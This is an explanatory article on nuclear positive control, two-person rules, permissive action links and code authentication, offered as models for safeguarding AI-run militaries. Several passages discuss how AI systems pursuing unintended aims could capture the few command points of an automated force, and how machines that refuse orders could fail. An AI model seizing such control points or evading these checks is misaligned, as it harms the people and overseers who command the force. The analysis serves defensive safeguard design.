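# Positive control and two-person rules as safeguards for AI-run militaries

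## What are positive control and two-person rules, and why are they proposed for AI-run forces?

States with nuclear weapons use positive control and two-person rules to keep those weapons under the command of the lawful authority. Positive control means that a force uses its weapons when, and only when, the lawful authority orders it to. A two-person rule requires two authorized people to be present for a critical task, each able to detect a wrong or unauthorized act by the other. Both practices took shape during the Cold War. Analysts now propose versions of them for conventional forces that hand much of their sensing, planning and fighting to artificial intelligence (AI), because such forces could let very few people command a great deal of violence.

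### Surety and positive control

Nuclear surety is the American umbrella term for whatever keeps nuclear weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control", as described in *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters. According to a footnote in the chapter, the US nuclear community has no universally accepted definition of the term. Safety is largely about accidents. The chance that a US warhead detonates before receiving the proper signals must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in any credible accident. Security is about theft, sabotage and unauthorized access. Control is about who can bring about the weapon's use, and it is the part with an obvious counterpart in a force of drones and AI planners. Engineers can estimate how a circuit will behave in a fire, but deliberate misuse is harder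 to quantify, so the defenses against it rely on codes, procedures and carefully vetted people.

"Positive control" once had a narrower meaning at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the US Air Force command that ran the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. In the 1958 *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, the head of the Air Force complained to the Joint Chiefs of Staff of marginal early warning, slow decision-making and a lack of authority to launch the bombers on alert. The proposed remedy was called "Fail Safe". Commanders would brief crews before takeoff to turn for home at a given point unless they received a "go" word. In trials, the word had reached 95% of the aircraft. The design accepted that crews in the other 5% would have flown home from a real war.

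The scheme's strict rule about attacking also allowed a looser rule about taking off. Because a bomber can turn around, the chief of staff felt able to instruct SAC's commander to launch the alert force automatically in a defense emergency. The same memorandum ruled this out for missiles, which nobody can call back after a false alarm.

The strict rule depended on crews following it. Burr (2010), writing for the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, describes a film that the Air Force made in 1963–64 to reassure the public about its positive control system but never released. The film leaves out the extent to which bomber crews could have used their weapons without authorization. Burr cites the memoir of Don Clawson, a former Air Force pilot, who recalled that the B-52 had no electronic interlock to stop a crew from arming and dropping its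 bombs. The rule prohibited unauthorized use but did little to physically prevent it, a gap that coded locks later narrowed on many weapons.

### The always/never dilemma

The political scientist Peter Feaver gave the underlying tension its usual name, the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons should always work when the lawful authority orders their use, and never without a valid order, but measures that serve one of these goals tend to make the other harder to meet.

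Pre-delegation means giving lower commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, along with the means to do it. Feaver (2017) told the US Senate in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* that this may thwart an enemy who plans to win with a first strike. Killing the president and cutting communications achieves little if a dozen generals can still retaliate. But each of those generals might also fire without permission, or by mistake in the confusion of battle. The Eisenhower administration accepted some of that risk by pre-delegating authority for emergencies. According to Burr, the program was among the most sensitive official secrets of the Cold War.

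Leaning toward "never" also carries risk. Feaver distinguishes a system that fails safe from one that fails "impotent", leaving the country unable to respond at all. An adversary who suspects that a system would fail impotent has a strong reason to strike early in a crisis. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety* (2020), a chapter of its doctrine, describes the same problem as a "usability paradox": the weapons must be usable enough to convince an enemy, but not so usable that one person's act or a mechanical error could set them off.

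Tight control can also backfire if people work around it. Feaver divides nuclear control into hardware (such as locks), software (the rules, including who holds the codes) and "wetware" (the people), and ranks the people as most important and the hardware as least. He told the senators that reviews of the US system more often turned up faults in the rules and the people than in the equipment. In one recurring fault, superiors imposed a cumbersome restriction, subordinates worked around it to get the job done, and the superiors no longer knew how their own system operated.

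That history should worry anyone who wants to apply similar controls to conventional forces, where the pressure to find work-arounds would probably be greater. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but a conventional force in a serious war fires its weapons all the time, and a procedure that adds two minutes to each shot would soon become unpopular with the people who have to follow it. The case for nuclear-style control is much stronger for rare and large decisions, such as committing a whole force of autonomous weapons, than for each engagement.

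### Authority and ability

Lewis and Tertrais (2019) compare launch arrangements across the nuclear-armed states in *Pressing the Button*. They distinguish authority, the legal right to order the use of a weapon, from ability, the physical power to use it, and this distinction is central to positive control and two-person rules. In most nuclear-armed countries, and perhaps all, the people with authority rank far above those with ability. The US president, for example, may order a launch but needs the crew in the launch center to carry it out, and the crew has no right to make that decision.

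A two-person rule splits the physical steps of using a weapon among several people so that none of them can complete the act alone. This makes it more likely that the weapon will be used only on the order of the person authorized to give one. Some states require two people to act simultaneously or to combine two halves of a code. Others place a verifying official beside the officer who gives the order, or run separate chains of command for launchers and warheads. Every nuclear-armed state claims to have such a rule somewhere in the process, except North Korea, about which little information exists.

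Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, the two-person rule requires both people to have passed a reliability screening and to know the task and its safety and security requirements. Each must also be able to promptly detect an incorrect act or improper procedure "with respect to the task to be performed". The check is therefore limited by the second person's knowledge and covers only the task being performed.

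The two-person rule does not change who has the authority to give the order. In the United States the president alone has it, and no second person has to agree. The rule guards against a disobedient officer but not against a president's bad judgment. Lewis and Tertrais think this gives one person too much latitude. They propose that Congress require the president to consult the vice president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs when time allows, though none of them would have a veto.

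Some informal resistance remains further down the chain of command. At least one US submarine captain has indicated that he would insist on confirmation and a justification if he received a launch order in peacetime. Lewis and Tertrais give this little weight, arguing that military discipline is strong and that even an irrational order might go through in a crisis. Still, people in the chain sometimes balk. Feaver observes that engineers could have removed people from the launch sequence decades ago, but that every generation of leaders has thought this foolhardy.

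### Why the idea has spread to AI

Conventional militaries rely on the same human friction, usually without thinking about it. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges 2026), an article for the research organization Forethought, describes how a command such as "Take and hold this island" passes down through many levels. Each level breaks it into smaller orders, until somebody is steering a particular ship to particular coordinates. Subordinates can question an order that does not fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly unlawful. Armies allow only a little of this, but enough that the whole force does not automatically follow a commander who has gone bad.

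If machines that obey perfectly replace human subordinates at every level, the force becomes faster and more coherent, but it loses the check provided by people who can refuse orders. Torges focuses on how few points in the network control a decisive share of the force, because a handful of points is far easier to capture than a thousand. A foreign hacker or an insider planning a coup could capture them, as could the AI systems themselves if they pursued aims their makers did not intend. Nuclear states have long had overwhelming force in the hands of a few people, so Torges looks to them for safeguards: authenticated orders, limits on how much of the force any one point can reach, and a requirement that more than one party agree before the force is committed.

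The argument assumes that the machines obey perfectly. Machines that could refuse an unlawful order would restore part of the check, and Torges lists such narrow refusals as a possible safeguard. But a machine that can refuse its commander creates another always/never problem, because it may refuse when it should obey.

### Three conditions of AI involvement

"AI-run military" is a loose phrase, and the safeguards do different work depending on where in the chain the AI sits.

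In the mildest condition, AI informs the approver, the person whose consent is needed before force is used. The usual tool is an AI decision-support system, software that uses AI to turn data into assessments, target lists or recommended actions for a human to approve. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, treats such systems as already in operational use and works through an example. Analysts ask the system to find targets. It combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts by nearby civilians, and returns a ranked list with confidence levels and estimates of harm to civilians. An analyst picks a target and requests strike options. The target prepares to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already on station, and the system reports that the available munition has a larger blast radius. The analyst, the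 commander and a military lawyer then weigh the risk of escape against the risk to civilians. People make every formal decision in this example, but the system supplies the list they choose from, the strike options and the estimates of harm.

AI may also relay orders and break them down. A human commander sets an objective, such as suppressing the air defenses in a sector (Torges's example), and a lead machine turns it into individual maneuvers and attacks for a swarm of drones. The commander's order can be genuine while the orders that reach the drones depart from what the commander meant. Checking the commander's identity will not reveal this, so somebody has to compare the drones' orders with the commander's.

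Finally, AI may carry out the orders. Torges points to the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, autonomous drones that fly under the direction of a single crewed aircraft. These drones replace human wingmen, who could have hesitated.

A force can be in one of these conditions without the others. A headquarters may take its target list from software and send human pilots, or human planners may write detailed orders for autonomous drones. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a paper on public support for military AI in nine countries, describes a similar range, from systems that offer options for people to accept or reject to systems that act without real-time human authorization. Toward the upper end, people monitor the systems instead of making the decisions. A fully AI-run military is at the far end, with machines providing information, relaying orders and carrying them out at every level,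 and the only human at the top. Torges presents it as a limiting case and argues that the danger grows well before a military reaches that point.

### A genuine order based on false information

Nuclear safeguards deal mainly with officers who act without orders and impostors who forge them. The two-person rule stops the rogue officer, and authentication stops the impostor by confirming that an order comes from the stated sender and has not been altered. Neither safeguard includes a check on the reasons for the order.

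Suppose a decision-support system mistakes a military exercise for preparations to attack, and the commander believes its assessment and orders a strike. The message carries the right codes, and two competent officers confirm it. Each would have caught an improper step by the other, but neither takes one. By definition, positive control has worked, because the lawful authority gave the order and the force obeyed. The central question about these safeguards is whether human authority means much when everyone involved is honest but misinformed.

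Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, thinks the standard promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches overlooks AI's influence on the information those humans act on. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he warns that AI may give leaders false confidence in that information, and that they may not know AI shaped it. He saw no evidence at the time that any nuclear state planned to build AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he thought AI was almost certain to enter related systems. A year later, Isabelle Williams wrote in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI was already moving into intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise. She doubts that anyone can say what meaningful human control is once decision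 makers depend on AI-generated assessments.

False information is an old problem in nuclear command. The 1958 U.S. Air Force memorandum predicted that future warning radars would pick up false targets, and it proposed launching forces that could be recalled. Feaver likewise holds that the best reforms give leaders more time to deliberate. Nuclear practice therefore remedies honest error through delay and reversibility, not through codes and second officers. Militaries want AI largely because it saves time, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that the faster pace leaves people with recommendations they can hardly verify under pressure. A force could adopt the codes and the second signature and still lose the minutes in which somebody might have noticed that the warning was wrong. A second approver can make up for that loss only by having information that does not come from the system that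 misled the first.

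## How does the two-person rule divide the power to launch?

The second person on a nuclear two-person team is there only to watch a task and catch anything that goes wrong in it. Using a weapon takes a series of such tasks, which American practice spreads over several people. How many people, and how far apart they sit, depends a good deal on whether the weapon is in a silo, on a submarine or on an aircraft.

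### What the rule requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) applies the rule to any operation with a US nuclear weapon or with certain designated components. Both people must be able to detect "incorrect or unauthorized procedures in the task being performed", so even a trustworthy observer does not qualify without understanding the task.

The rule covers honest mistakes as well as deliberate misuse. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), an instruction since replaced, its purpose is to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". Units marked out "no-lone zones" around weapons and critical parts. The rule was violated if one person alone in such a zone had the opportunity to tamper, even if nothing happened. Team members could briefly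 lose sight of each other if this created no such opportunity. For example, one could use a lavatory inside the zone if it gave no access to the weapon. Team members who saw an unauthorized act had to take immediate steps to stop it.

A few rules also require the checkers to be independent of the people they check. Before a simulated launch test on a Minuteman III, the US land-based missile, a two-person team must physically confirm that the ignition cable is disconnected and the safety pins are in place. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) bar anyone who prepared the missile from joining that team. The two officers in a launch crew lack this independence, since they sit in the same room and read the same message.

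### A Minuteman launch

In *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 report for the Federation of American Scientists, Knight-Boyle follows a launch order from the president to the crews. A squadron has 50 missiles and five two-officer crews, each crew in its own launch control center.

On an ordinary shift, one of the two officers may sleep. Both must be awake whenever someone has unlocked the container that holds the authenticators, whenever code values are in the equipment, and usually whenever a visitor is in the room. The only visitors exempt from this rule are a few senior commanders, such as the head of the wing, who do not know the current unlock codes and have never seen the studies of how an unauthorized launch might happen. The Air Force evidently worries about anyone who has both this knowledge and access. A Department of Defense directive similarly bars people with "Sigma 14" clearance,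 which covers ways of defeating a weapon's controls, from two-person teams that could reach a weapon.

The launch order reaches the crews within seconds as a coded message. The officers open a safe that has two locks, only one of which each officer can open, and take out a sealed authenticator, a card with printed codes. They compare these codes with those in the message. Both officers must authenticate the order before the crew sends any command to enable or launch a missile. A forged message should fail this comparison, and the second officer may catch a mistake by the first.

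The crew then enters the number of the strike plan, which assigns the missiles their targets, and unlocks the missiles with codes from the order. At the appointed time, the officers turn their launch keys together. The key switches are too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed, according to *Two-man rule*, an entry in The President and the Bomb, an online reference work on launch authority. An officer who has gone rogue or is being blackmailed therefore cannot complete this step alone.

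Even then, the crew has only cast a vote. A prompt launch requires votes from two of the squadron's five centers, so at least four officers in two separate places must act. If only one center votes, a timer of at least 30 minutes starts, giving the other crews time to notice and cancel the command. They must start canceling it immediately if they see signs that it is unauthorized. The timer suggests that a lone vote would take effect if nobody canceled it, presumably so that one surviving crew could still retaliate after an attack. The voting system thus reflects both sides of the always/never dilemma.

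Voting gives dissenters very little power, because an officer who refuses can block only their own crew's vote. Knight-Boyle points out that the launch would go ahead even if six of the ten officers refused to take part. To prevent a second vote, at least one officer in each of four centers would have to refuse, and the fifth crew's vote would still start the timer.

The U.S. Air Force rules also cover the loss of the other centers. At least two centers must normally be able to monitor each missile and block its launch. If only one can, its crew must in peacetime use a control panel that holds the code to block a launch but no code to start one. At high readiness, the Air Force can bring live launch panels to that center, but it must then put two full crews in the room, and both must authenticate an order. The second crew in effect replaces the second center, but the two crews are no longer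 physically separated.

### Submarines and aircraft

A missile submarine has no second launch center that can outvote it or cancel its command. The captain and the executive officer open a safe to get the "fire-control" key, and a launch reportedly takes four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. The missiles would be ready about 15 minutes after the order arrived, by Knight-Boyle's account, whereas land-based missiles could fire in as little as two minutes. The other three officers serve under the captain, and all four depend on the same radio message. Dividing the tasks therefore protects well against one rogue officer, even the captain, but less well against a mistake the whole crew shares.

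On bombers, the rule applies long before anyone can release a weapon. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for U.S. Strategic Bomber Aircraft* (2024) require at least two qualified aircrew to start the engines or taxi with nuclear weapons aboard, and two qualified people in the cockpit even when a vehicle tows the aircraft. On the B-2, the pilot and the mission commander have separate consent panels with switches for unlocking and pre-arming the weapons. The switches stay off under closed guards. Each guard has safety wire and a seal, which does not prevent access to the switch but shows if someone has touched it.

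Bomber crews must also keep their weapons in a safe condition until they have authority to pre-arm them. Crews whose aircraft have the necessary cockpit controls must relock the weapons when a recall message arrives.

The two-person rule is weakest on fighters, because the F-35A and many F-16s have only one seat. The regulations allow specific exceptions to the rule and cite "alert fly" as an example. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for U.S./NATO Dual Capable Aircraft* (2022), which cover fighters that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, compensate with controls on the ground. During an engine run-up, a physical barrier must block an unauthorized takeoff. A loaded fighter may not move under its own power without an authenticated message, unless it must move to keep the weapon safe. Where an allied air force would fly the mission, American custodians keep the bomb until they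 receive a valid order. The Department of Defense manual requires that order to arrive through both the US and the NATO chains of command.

Once the pilot is airborne, however, no colleague is in the cockpit to object. The remaining safeguards are the coded lock on the bomb and the pilot's own reliability.

### Choosing the people

The rule would offer little protection if the two people were easy to corrupt or likely to break down together. Anyone who controls, handles or has access to a US nuclear weapon, or has access to sealed authenticators, must therefore qualify under a personnel reliability program. The program screens people before they start and monitors them for as long as they hold the job. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) lists criteria that include dependability, technical skill, emotional stability, sound judgment and allegiance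 to the United States. The 2013 Air Force instruction also barred two people with only interim certification from forming a team, and anyone with interim certification from flying a single-seat aircraft carrying nuclear weapons.

Another criterion is "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". This makes sense for a force that must respond to a genuine order in minutes, but it presumably also filters out some of the people most inclined to question such an order. Because the program selects for people who will follow the procedure, and the procedure requires them to carry out a valid order, a crew member's willingness to refuse is an unreliable safeguard.

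The table sets each measure against the threats it addresses and those it leaves open.

| Measure | Threats it addresses | Threats it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two officers compare the order with a sealed authenticator | A forged or garbled message; a misreading by one officer | A genuine order based on false information |
| Safe with two locks | One officer secretly taking the authenticators or keys | Collusion between the two officers |
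| Two keys, far apart | A lone rogue or blackmailed officer; an accidental turn | An intruder who controls both officers |
| Votes from two centers, with power to cancel | A rogue or captured crew; a mistake confined to one center | A mistake that reaches every center |
| Four officers for a submarine launch | One rogue officer, including the captain | A shared mistake on board, with no outside crew to cancel the launch |
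| Seals and separate consent panels on bombers | Hidden tampering; arming by one crew member | Collusion; a mistaken order that nobody recalls in time |
| Barrier and authenticated message for fighters | An unauthorized takeoff | A lone pilot's misconduct in flight |
| Personnel reliability program | Unstable, disloyal or incompetent staff | Reliable people with bad information |

These measures make misuse less likely but don't rule it out. The Department of Defense manual defines "preventing" an event as minimizing its possibility, without absolute assurance. The department therefore layers the measures so that no single failure defeats them all. Layering works best when the layers fail for different reasons. If leaders order a launch because of a false belief, most of the layers fail for the same reason, because every crew below receives a valid order.

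### What the crew can check

Launch crews check that an order is valid, but they have neither the means nor the duty to check the facts behind it. Air Force doctrine in *Annex 3-72 Nuclear Operations*, quoted in *The President and the Bomb*, describes procedures to ensure that an execution order is "valid and authentic", and constant training so that crews respond to it quickly and accurately. The message, reportedly only about 150 characters long, contains the strike plan, the launch time and the codes, but not the radar tracks or intelligence that persuaded the president. Even if it did include them, a crew could hardly evaluate them in two minutes.

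In an emergency, commanders may deviate from most safety rules, but they may never use a weapon without a valid, authenticated order. American service members must refuse an illegal order, but a crew that sees only a plan number and a time has almost no way to judge whether the order is legal. In the 1970s the Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering, who had asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

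Questions about the facts belong higher up, at the command center that receives the president's decision. Robert Kehler, a retired general who headed US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were at stake. Officers would have time to ask such questions and bring in senior advisers if the president called without warning on a quiet day. But if missiles seemed to be on their way, the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, and the officers would have even less time to raise doubts.

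The closest equivalent to a two-person rule for checking facts is the warning system, which compares data from two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and ground radars. Something that causes a false reading on a heat sensor may well not cause one on a radar. But Knight-Boyle notes that a president under pressure might order a launch before the ground radar data arrived.

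### How other states divide the power

Other nuclear-armed states also divide the physical steps of a launch, but little has been published about their crews. More is known about who takes part in the decision. Lewis and Tertrais find that countries led by a prime minister (the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan and Israel) tend to expect a collective decision, even where the prime minister could legally act alone. France and Russia are closer to the American model, in which the president decides alone. Observers have considered China's process more collective, though that may have changed under Xi Jinping. In many countries, but not the United States, a civilian defense chief or the head of the general staff has an important role. Russia's Perimetr system is sometimes confused with a fully automatic "dead hand", but it must be switched on, and a person still takes part in the decision.

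A second participant in the decision can ask whether the attack is real, unlike a second launch officer. Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that adversaries consider collective systems less credible, which weakens the usual argument for leaving the choice to one person. The value of extra participants would depend on what they know. Cabinet members who have all heard the same briefing can question its logic but have little means of checking its facts.

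## How do coded locks and authenticated orders work?

Launch crews use one kind of code to unlock a weapon and another to check who sent an order and whether anyone changed it on the way. For much of the Cold War, parts of the American arsenal had only one kind.

### Locks for weapons in allied countries

Around 1960 the United States was placing more nuclear weapons at NATO bases in Europe, many of them for allied pilots to use. In December 1960 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear program for Congress, toured the bases with the Los Alamos physicist Harold Agnew as its scientific adviser. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a textbook chapter by the computer scientist Ross Anderson, quotes an account of what such visitors found. A German or Turkish aircraft stood ready, loaded with working nuclear weapons and with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American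 control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry at the German airfield said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, and Agnew told the sentry to shoot the bomb instead.

Agnew already knew of a device that might help, which Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, traces to a safety problem. Engineers at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, were fitting warheads with sensors that blocked arming until they detected the forces of flight. Those sensors had nothing to detect in demolition charges, which soldiers carry to the target by hand, so Sandia engineer Don Wilkes invented a switch that closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside. Agnew realized that the same switch could control who used a weapon, if the right people kept the pulses secret.

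The armed services were wary. Some official studies in 1961 concluded that guards were enough and recommended no new hardware. The services also insisted on changing the name from "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link" (PAL).

In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered the devices for all US nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would fire them. Anderson presents the order as a response to the Cuban missile crisis, but the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) is dated four months earlier. It came with a memorandum from Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four possible aims:

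- stopping a single deranged person;
- meeting the legal and political requirements of US control;
- preventing unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or a battle;
- making a weapon useless to a group or government that seized it.

Anderson infers that the deranged officer was the main worry because that threat comes first on the list. The order is weak evidence, since Wiesner ranked the aims by technical difficulty and thought existing measures had already met the first at least in part. The last could not be met until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when somebody tried to bypass the lock.

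Wiesner priced five programs. The narrowest, at about $3 million, covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft kept on alert. Kennedy chose the widest, which Wiesner expected to cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. Work on the Jupiters was already under way. Sandia National Laboratories' *History of the Mk 49 Warhead* dates the request for a lock to April 1962 and the refitting of the warheads to late September. Accounts differ on whether the missiles in Turkey had locks when the Cuban missile crisis began in October.

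Wiesner also saw that installing a lock would not settle who controlled the weapon, because the code could be held at any level of command. In an emergency, commanders could give it to the American custodian beside the weapon, which would restore the same readiness and level of control as before the lock was installed. He called the rest "a communication and management problem", and much of the later history of PALs is about that problem.

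### Why the lock sits deep in the weapon

The first program used whatever locks were available. Bombs and longer-range missiles were to get an electromechanical lock that opened only with a preset number. Some bombs that could not easily take one would get a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, a part the weapon needed to work. Troops would keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents. The Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for use near the front line, was to get no lock because nobody had found one that fitted.

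Replacing these early locks took decades. Published descriptions, which leave out most of the engineering, give roughly this sequence:

| Type of lock | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 to 5 digits | Blocks a socket, a circuit or access to the arming controls |
| Category A PAL | 4 digits | Electromechanical switch for missile warheads; crews enter the code on the ground |
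| Category B PAL | 4 digits | For bombs; some aircraft let the crew enter the code from the cockpit; later versions limit the number of tries |
| Category D PAL | 6 digits, with several codes per weapon | Can unlock selected groups of weapons; separate codes for training and for disabling the weapon |
| Category F PAL | 12 digits | Disables the weapon after too many wrong codes |

The limit on tries matters more than the length of the code. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, and a thief trying one every ten seconds would get through them all in about 28 hours. If the lock allowed only ten tries, the thief's chance of success would be one in a thousand with a four-digit code and one in a hundred billion with a twelve-digit code.

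A thief who cannot guess the code might still bypass the lock. If the code only operates a switch on the outer casing, someone with tools and time can connect the wires behind it. This was a serious weakness for weapons in allied countries, since a host government that seized one could work on it for weeks. Designers therefore moved the PAL deep inside the weapon, where reaching it meant taking the weapon apart, and later made weapons that disable themselves if anyone tries. Anderson reports that the goal is to prevent even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory from detonating the weapon without the code. Outsiders have no good way to check whether current weapons meet this goal.

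Giving every weapon the same code was unsafe because a technician who opened one to replace its power supply might learn the code. But a president might need to release hundreds of weapons at once. The solution was to let small batches share a code and to create a master code from which equipment could work out each batch's code. A technician who learns one batch code must not be able to work out the master code from it. According to Anderson, US systems now use public-key cryptography for this, which relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and practically impossible to reverse.

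The PAL is only one of the barriers in a warhead. American designers require authorization, the right environment and intent before the warhead can explode. The PAL controls authorization, and sensors check the environment, for example whether a missile warhead has been through the expected flight. Intent means that the officer commanding the aircraft, ship or other unit has unmistakably ordered the weapon's use. The Department of Defense handbook says that designers may not store the intent signal in the weapon, so a human has to enter it.

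Sandia insisted on keeping PALs separate from safety devices, even though both are switches in the arming circuit. Stevens explains that they need to close at different times. A safety switch should close as late as possible, after the weapon has irrevocably left for its target. The PAL's switch should close as soon as a valid authorization arrives, so that the weapon is ready. The Air Force put readiness ahead of safety with one bomb carried by aging F-4 fighters. The aircraft had no equipment to send the safety signal in flight, so the Air Force bypassed that safety switch when it loaded the bomb. The fighters then stood on peacetime alert with one of the bomb's two main protections against accidental detonation disabled.

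### Codes that arrive with the order

Missile crews depend less on a lock in the warhead than on codes in the wider weapon system. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter from an older safety manual, distinguishes these codes from permissive action links (PALs). Land-based missiles need a code before they can launch, and the bombs and cruise missiles on strategic bombers need one before their arming circuits will work. The military may also remove an essential part and store it elsewhere until a release order arrives.

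On silo and submarine missiles, technicians unlock the PAL before they fit the warheads to the missile and the crew takes over, according to *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020). The crew then has the launch keys but lacks a separate unlock code, which comes with the order.

A permissive action link (PAL) and a launch code withheld from the crew protect against different people. A PAL stays with the weapon, so it still works if the weapon is stolen. A withheld code guards against an unauthorized launch by the crew, who already have the missile, but fences, guards and the silo itself have to stop a thief. Withholding the code also means the crew cannot launch without the message, because the transmission that orders them to fire contains the code. If an enemy destroys every transmitter before the message is sent, even a loyal crew with a working missile cannot launch it.

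### From the president's card to the crew's safe

The Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* lists four functions of the American command system: detecting and describing an attack, bringing the president and senior advisers together to assess it, sending an authenticated decision to the forces, and keeping control of the surviving forces. The release codes belong to the third function, so they are read aloud only after the president has heard the warning and chosen a response.

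The checks made after an order is given must establish whether the person who gave it is the lawful authority, whether the message that reaches the crew is genuine and current, and whether that crew may act on it.

A military aide stays close to the president, carrying a briefcase of prepared attack options nicknamed the "football". The president also has a laminated card of codes, the "biscuit". To order a strike, the president contacts the Pentagon's command center, where a duty officer reads out a challenge of a few letters. The president answers with the matching reply from the card. If the reply is correct, the officer accepts that the caller is the president or, if the president is dead, the next surviving person in the chain of command. The National Security Agency issues new codes every day. When a new president takes office, the outgoing president's codes stop working and the successor's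 card becomes active.

The reply proves only that the caller has the right card. This is still better than relying on a familiar voice, which software can now imitate. But presidents have not always had the card with them. Jimmy Carter reportedly left one in a suit that went to the dry cleaner, and Ronald Reagan lost his at the hospital after a gunman shot him in 1981. The vice president has a card too, partly for such cases.

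The command center then turns the decision into an emergency action message and sends it directly to the crews, who never speak to the president. The crews check the message against sealed authenticators that they received long before by a separate route. An enemy who has taken over the radio link would therefore still need the authenticators to forge an order.

The government does not publish the method, but Anderson shows the principle with a toy example. A commander needs to order an attack on either country A or country B by sending a three-digit number. The commander and the subordinate secretly agree that even numbers mean A, odd numbers mean B, and a genuine order leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337. The order to attack A can then be 686 (2 × 337 + 12), and the order to attack B is 349 (337 + 12).

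An impostor who knows the method but not the secrets has a 1 in 337 chance of inventing a valid order, but can alter a real one successfully every time. If the impostor intercepts 349 and adds 337, the result is 686, which passes the check and sends the missiles to the other country. A good authentication code must therefore resist both altered and invented messages, and designers have to calculate the two risks separately.

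The commander must also use each secret only once, so that an enemy gains nothing by recording an order and replaying it later. These one-time codes can be proved secure however much computing power the attacker has, as long as the attacker doesn't learn the secrets. They can also be shorter than digital signatures, which helps on the very slow radio links to submerged submarines.

A genuine, current message may unlock only some of a crew's missiles. For a limited strike, Blair and colleagues explain, the president's choice releases a selective unlock code that works only for specific missiles and targets. The crews have the keys for their other missiles but not the codes. There is also a universal unlock code, which would let crews on land and at sea launch all their missiles.

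Blair and colleagues worry that after a first limited strike, a president who is about to board a helicopter and fears losing communications would have good reason to approve backup strikes in advance, or even to release the universal code. Crews and command posts would then hold working codes for attacks that nobody had finally decided on. The codes would still work if the president later chose to stop, so the National Security Agency would have to issue new ones, and couriers would have to take them, with the associated equipment, to every missile base and submarine. Recoding a missile base often takes a full day, and a submarine might need days or weeks just to return to port.

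The president can avoid most of this danger by choosing a selective code with no backup options. The pressure to choose otherwise would be strong, though, and the design lets the president give permission much more quickly than take it back. The Department of Defense says its command system is meant to ensure the authorized "employment and termination" of nuclear operations, but the codes are better suited to starting those operations than to ending them.

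### Weapons and states without PALs

PALs spread slowly even within the United States. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963) postponed a decision on locks for the main land-based missile until a feasibility report was ready. Coded controls came later, and people still dispute whether the Air Force set the codes to all zeros. About half the American warheads in Europe still had four-digit locks twenty years after Kennedy's directive.

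The Navy resisted coded locks the longest because thieves could hardly reach a warhead on a submarine, no ally had custody of it, and a submarine might lose contact with headquarters just when its missiles were needed. The Navy relied instead on procedures that involved much of the crew, and added coded controls to its missile submarines only in the 1990s.

Britain went further in the same direction. Its government feared that under an American-style system, an attack that killed the national leadership could leave a submarine captain unable to arm the missiles. British submarines therefore carry the arming material in safes under the officers' control, together with a letter from the prime minister on when to use the weapons. If the officers agree, they can fire. This preserves the deterrent if the government is destroyed, but no code held in London can stop officers who agree to misuse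 the weapons.

When the United States approached the Soviet Union about lock technology in 1971, the Soviets declined, reportedly because they preferred to have people watch other people. The Soviet Union evidently had some coded controls by the time it broke up in 1991. Ukraine then had thousands of warheads on its territory but could not readily use them, because Moscow held the codes and ran the command system.

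After 2001, American officials considered sharing PAL technology with Pakistan but concluded that the law did not allow it. Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons, and Pakistan is believed to have built its own version. Any state that buys its locks abroad faces the same problem, because the designer may keep a way to lock the weapons.

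### The conditions that made the codes workable

The American scheme demands a lot of the people who run it. Anderson recounts a test showing that chip fragments a millimeter across could survive when a control device on an airborne command post destroyed itself. Engineers then rewrote the software to split each key into two parts and store them more than a millimeter apart. For codes on the ground, the Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2015) refers staff to a separate technical manual, shared with the Department of Defense, on handling codes and PAL-equipped weapons.

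A state can manage this for a few thousand weapons that are always kept under guard. The job is easier because real orders are so rare. Crews have practiced constantly for decades without receiving a genuine order to launch, so the authorities can replace codes on a schedule and investigate every irregularity. Planners also choose most targets and write the strike plans long in advance, so the message can refer to a plan by number and the selective codes can match that plan.

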